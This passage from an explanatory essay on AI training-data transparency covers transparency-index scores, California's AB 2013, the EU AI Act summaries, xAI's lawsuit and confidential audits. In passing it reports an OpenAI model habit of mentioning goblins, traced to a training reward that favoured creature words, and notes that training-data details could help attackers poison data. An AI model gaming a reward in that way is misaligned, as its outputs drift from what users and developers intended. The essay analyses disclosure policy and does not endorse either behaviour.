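| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 | 33% | 20% |
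| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 | 0% | 0% |

Companies disclosed least about data properties (15% on average). They did little better on how people use their models (25%), the computing power used for training (26%) and the models' wider impact (29%). Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model, so outsiders could not judge how much the overlap had raised the scores.

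Some of the information would help someone trace a fault. All 13 companies published a change log, and seven said which models theirs was derived from. But only about half described the stages of training and the aim of each, where an investigator might learn that a reward was involved.

The five companies that published their models' weights scored higher on average than the other eight, but three of them, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, finished in the bottom half. Writer kept its weights private and came second. Publishing the weights earns one point directly, but leaves questions about data, labour and computing power unanswered. Meta, for example, published Llama 4's weights without a technical report.

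Who a company sells to seems to matter more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model and may ask where its data came from. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use is less likely to ask. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so this is at best part of the explanation.

### What a score does not measure

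The index's scorers judge whether a statement contains the required information, not whether it is true, and they generally cannot check it against the company's internal records. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that IBM answered almost every question.

The index also does not measure whether a company behaves well. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper on the first edition, warned that people would mistake it for a measure of responsibility, and that companies could use transparency to deflect further scrutiny. A company that clearly discloses bad pay for data workers can earn a point, while a company that pays them well but publishes nothing about it does not.

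Developers can also raise their scores without becoming much more open. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the paper on the second edition, says that each company chose which of its models to submit and might have picked the one it had documented best. It also says that the bar for points was low and that scorers often gave companies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The 2025 edition raised the bar and gave companies sample answers. This made the reports easier to compare, but almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples, which suggests that a company can also learn to tailor its answers to the index.

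For most purposes, the individual answers are more useful than the total score. Because all the indicators count equally, a reader can learn little from the total about whether a developer has published what they need. The firm behind the refund chatbot would want to see the base model's change log and to know its training stages and aims, and whether the provider serves a compressed version. It would not need the organisation chart or the amount of water used in training, which add just as many points to the score.

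### Summaries required by law

Lawmakers in California and the European Union have required developers to publish some information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces these rules partly to academics who campaigned for an AI equivalent of food nutrition labels.

California's law is known by its bill number, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to the public in the state, including free systems and those released since 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics that a summary must cover. They include:

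- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed
- whether the data includes personal information or material under copyright
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- how and why the developer cleaned it
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law also covers companies that substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning it. The firm behind the refund chatbot would therefore probably have to publish its own summary. An entry such as "customer-service conversations, 2019 to 2024" could help the shop just as a dated datasheet would. AB 2013 sets no penalty, but the state could probably enforce it under its general law against unfair competition.

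Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to penalise companies that ignore it since 2 August 2026. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the EU AI Office's template for these summaries accepts broad ranges instead of precise figures, and that providers ignore even this loose standard. Its example is the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lists data that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", a description that excludes very little.

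The summaries can be hard to find. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, from a research group in Ireland that studies AI accountability, reports that the group could find none for 46 models and that the summaries it did examine were vague and incomplete. The count is preliminary, and the group asks readers to send in any summaries it missed. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that Hugging Face had already filled in the template in detail, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions. The template is evidently usable, at least for a developer that works in the open and has less to protect.

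Wan and colleagues designed their 2025 data indicators to match the EU template, and expected the new disclosure duty to raise scores from 2026. A new edition would be a good test of whether the law has made companies disclose more.

### One company's summary and a known fault

OpenAI's models tend to mention goblins, a fault whose cause is understood fairly well, so it can be used to test the company's summary for California. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Popular AI and Orr, 2026), the summary lists public internet data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It covers OpenAI's systems together and dates the start of the company's data collection to around 2018.

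| An investigator's question | What the summary offers | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did an earlier model write some of the training text? | OpenAI uses synthetic data | Which model wrote it, and which release used it |
| Did people teach the habit? | Users and human trainers supplied some data | The trainers' instructions and sample answers |
| What changed in GPT-5.1? | One description for OpenAI's systems as a group | A separate account of each release |
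| When did the goblins enter the data? | Collection began around 2018 | Dates for each dataset |
| Did training reward creature words? | Nothing, because the law asks about datasets | The reward signals and the answers they favoured |

The summary shows that the feedback loop OpenAI later described was possible, but a similar summary from any developer that uses synthetic data would show the same. Even a list of every dataset would not have revealed the Nerdy reward.

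Other readers learn a little more from OpenAI's summary. Someone deciding whether to share private information with ChatGPT learns that OpenAI uses some user information for training. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing learns much less. Popular AI notes that AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works, and Orr adds that OpenAI's summary does not tell copyright holders whether their property was included.

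OpenAI's later account of the goblins was far more useful than its legal summary, although no law required it. Neither that account nor Anthropic's accounts of faults in Claude would score points on the index, which has indicators for reports of security incidents and misuse but none for explaining why a model or product started behaving badly.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and security

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI says that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

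California answers that a summary is a factual statement about a product, that it helps people compare systems and trace the sources of bias, and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. One weakness in this reply is that the statute doesn't require developers to report on bias or what they did about it, as the legal think tank LawAI points out.

In early March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. His order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force and the constitutional questions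 are still open.

LawAI writes that if the court accepts xAI's argument on appeal, this would cast doubt on other AI transparency rules in California and New York, and perhaps on disclosure rules in finance and environmental law. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. That question is difficult for the state because its law, which requires a "high-level" summary of 12 broad topics, doesn't make the limit clear.

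The trade-secret argument is strongest for details such as the exact mixture of data, which a developer may have spent millions of dollars finding. It is much weaker for disclosing that a company uses web pages and synthetic text, since its rivals already assume that. IBM satisfied every upstream indicator and still sells its models. But IBM competes largely on trust, and a company whose main advantage is the most capable model could lose more by being equally open.

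Fear of copyright suits discourages disclosure as well as record-keeping. Wan and colleagues cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement as an example of such a suit. This fear is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy, though it is understandable that companies want to avoid being sued. If the training was lawful, disclosure should cost the company mainly legal fees, and if it wasn't, the people whose work the company used have a good claim to know.

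Google also raised security concerns, telling the index's researchers that details of training data could help attackers poison it and that figures on computing power could help them reverse-engineer a model. The first concern is reasonable for some details, since an attacker who knew which websites a developer repeats seven times in training would know where to plant documents. A public summary that just lists "websites" as a source would not help an attacker do this. Security concerns also don't rule out all disclosure, since Google and Anthropic both told the index enough about how they protect their weights to earn its point for that.

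Some developers don't have the information. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that models built over several years, or on public datasets and other companies' models, may contain data whose origin and licence nobody can now establish. The refund firm could describe its own transcripts but not the base model's pretraining text. "Unknown" would be a useful answer there, because a buyer would learn from it that nobody in the supply chain can trace that part of the data.

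### Why contents are not enough

Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders can't judge a model without basic facts about its data. Two organisations and several AI researchers say in a brief to the appeals court that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief arguing that large technology companies hold a monopoly on information about systems people use every day.

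Orr agrees that developers disclose too little, but doubts that longer lists of contents would make them accountable. A list does not explain why a developer included one source and excluded another. For instance, developers have to choose which pages their crawlers visit first, and research on crawling has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language pages from institutions. A developer who summarises the result as "publicly available web data" conceals that choice. Orr also objects that when developers give a neater account of their decisions afterwards, readers don't see that the developers could have decided differently.

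In the refund case, Orr is more right about prevention than about diagnosis. The firm could identify the old transcripts from their dates alone, but to prevent a similar error it would also need to know why they were included. If an employee chose them because customers had rated those conversations highly, choosing by ratings again might bring other outdated promises into the next version.

Requiring companies to publish their reasons would not solve this on its own, because they would probably publish flattering ones. Someone has to be able to compare the published reasons with emails, trial results and rejected options from the time. The commentary *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* makes a related complaint about form-filling. It argues that Anthropic's summary for California fails the spirit of AB 2013, but also that the law demands precision about some unimportant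 things.

### Confidential access for regulators and auditors

A developer could show those records to a regulator or an independent auditor under a duty of confidence, and the public would see only the findings. For example, an auditor could search the training data for test questions and publish a result such as "4% of the test questions appeared in the training data". The data and the test would stay private, rivals would learn almost nothing, and customers would have an independently checked figure.

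The EU has adopted part of this approach, since the AI Office can request details that neither the public nor downstream developers receive. Elsewhere, such access depends mostly on what companies allow. One indicator in the 2025 index concerns whether any third party has direct access to the training data. The published results imply that at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and possibly Writer, earned that point. Outside access to finished models is more common, and five companies named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks.

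Business customers sometimes get private access too. According to the paper on the 2024 index, companies selling to businesses tend to give information directly to their customers, and some asked for certain indicators to be marked "not applicable". A company with a low score can therefore still keep its customers well informed. For the refund firm, a contract that gives it the provider's records after a serious fault might be more useful than any public summary.

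Confidential access also has weaknesses. The public has to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see, and the developer may be paying that auditor. A regulator may have too few staff to read what it receives. The developer might also show the auditor a cleaner dataset than the one it used. The developer could publish a hash of the training data when it releases the model, but as with hashed logs, this would not prove that the hashed files were the ones used in training.

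An auditor also cannot anticipate every question. A report that checked for copyright material and personal data would not help a shop whose chatbot had begun promising 60-day returns. Anyone who later discovers a new problem can use a public summary, including people no regulator would have thought to ask. It therefore makes sense to publish facts that many people can use and that place little burden on the developer, such as sources, dates, parent models and changes between versions, and to reserve confidential access for the exact data mixture, the reward signals and the records of why people chose them.
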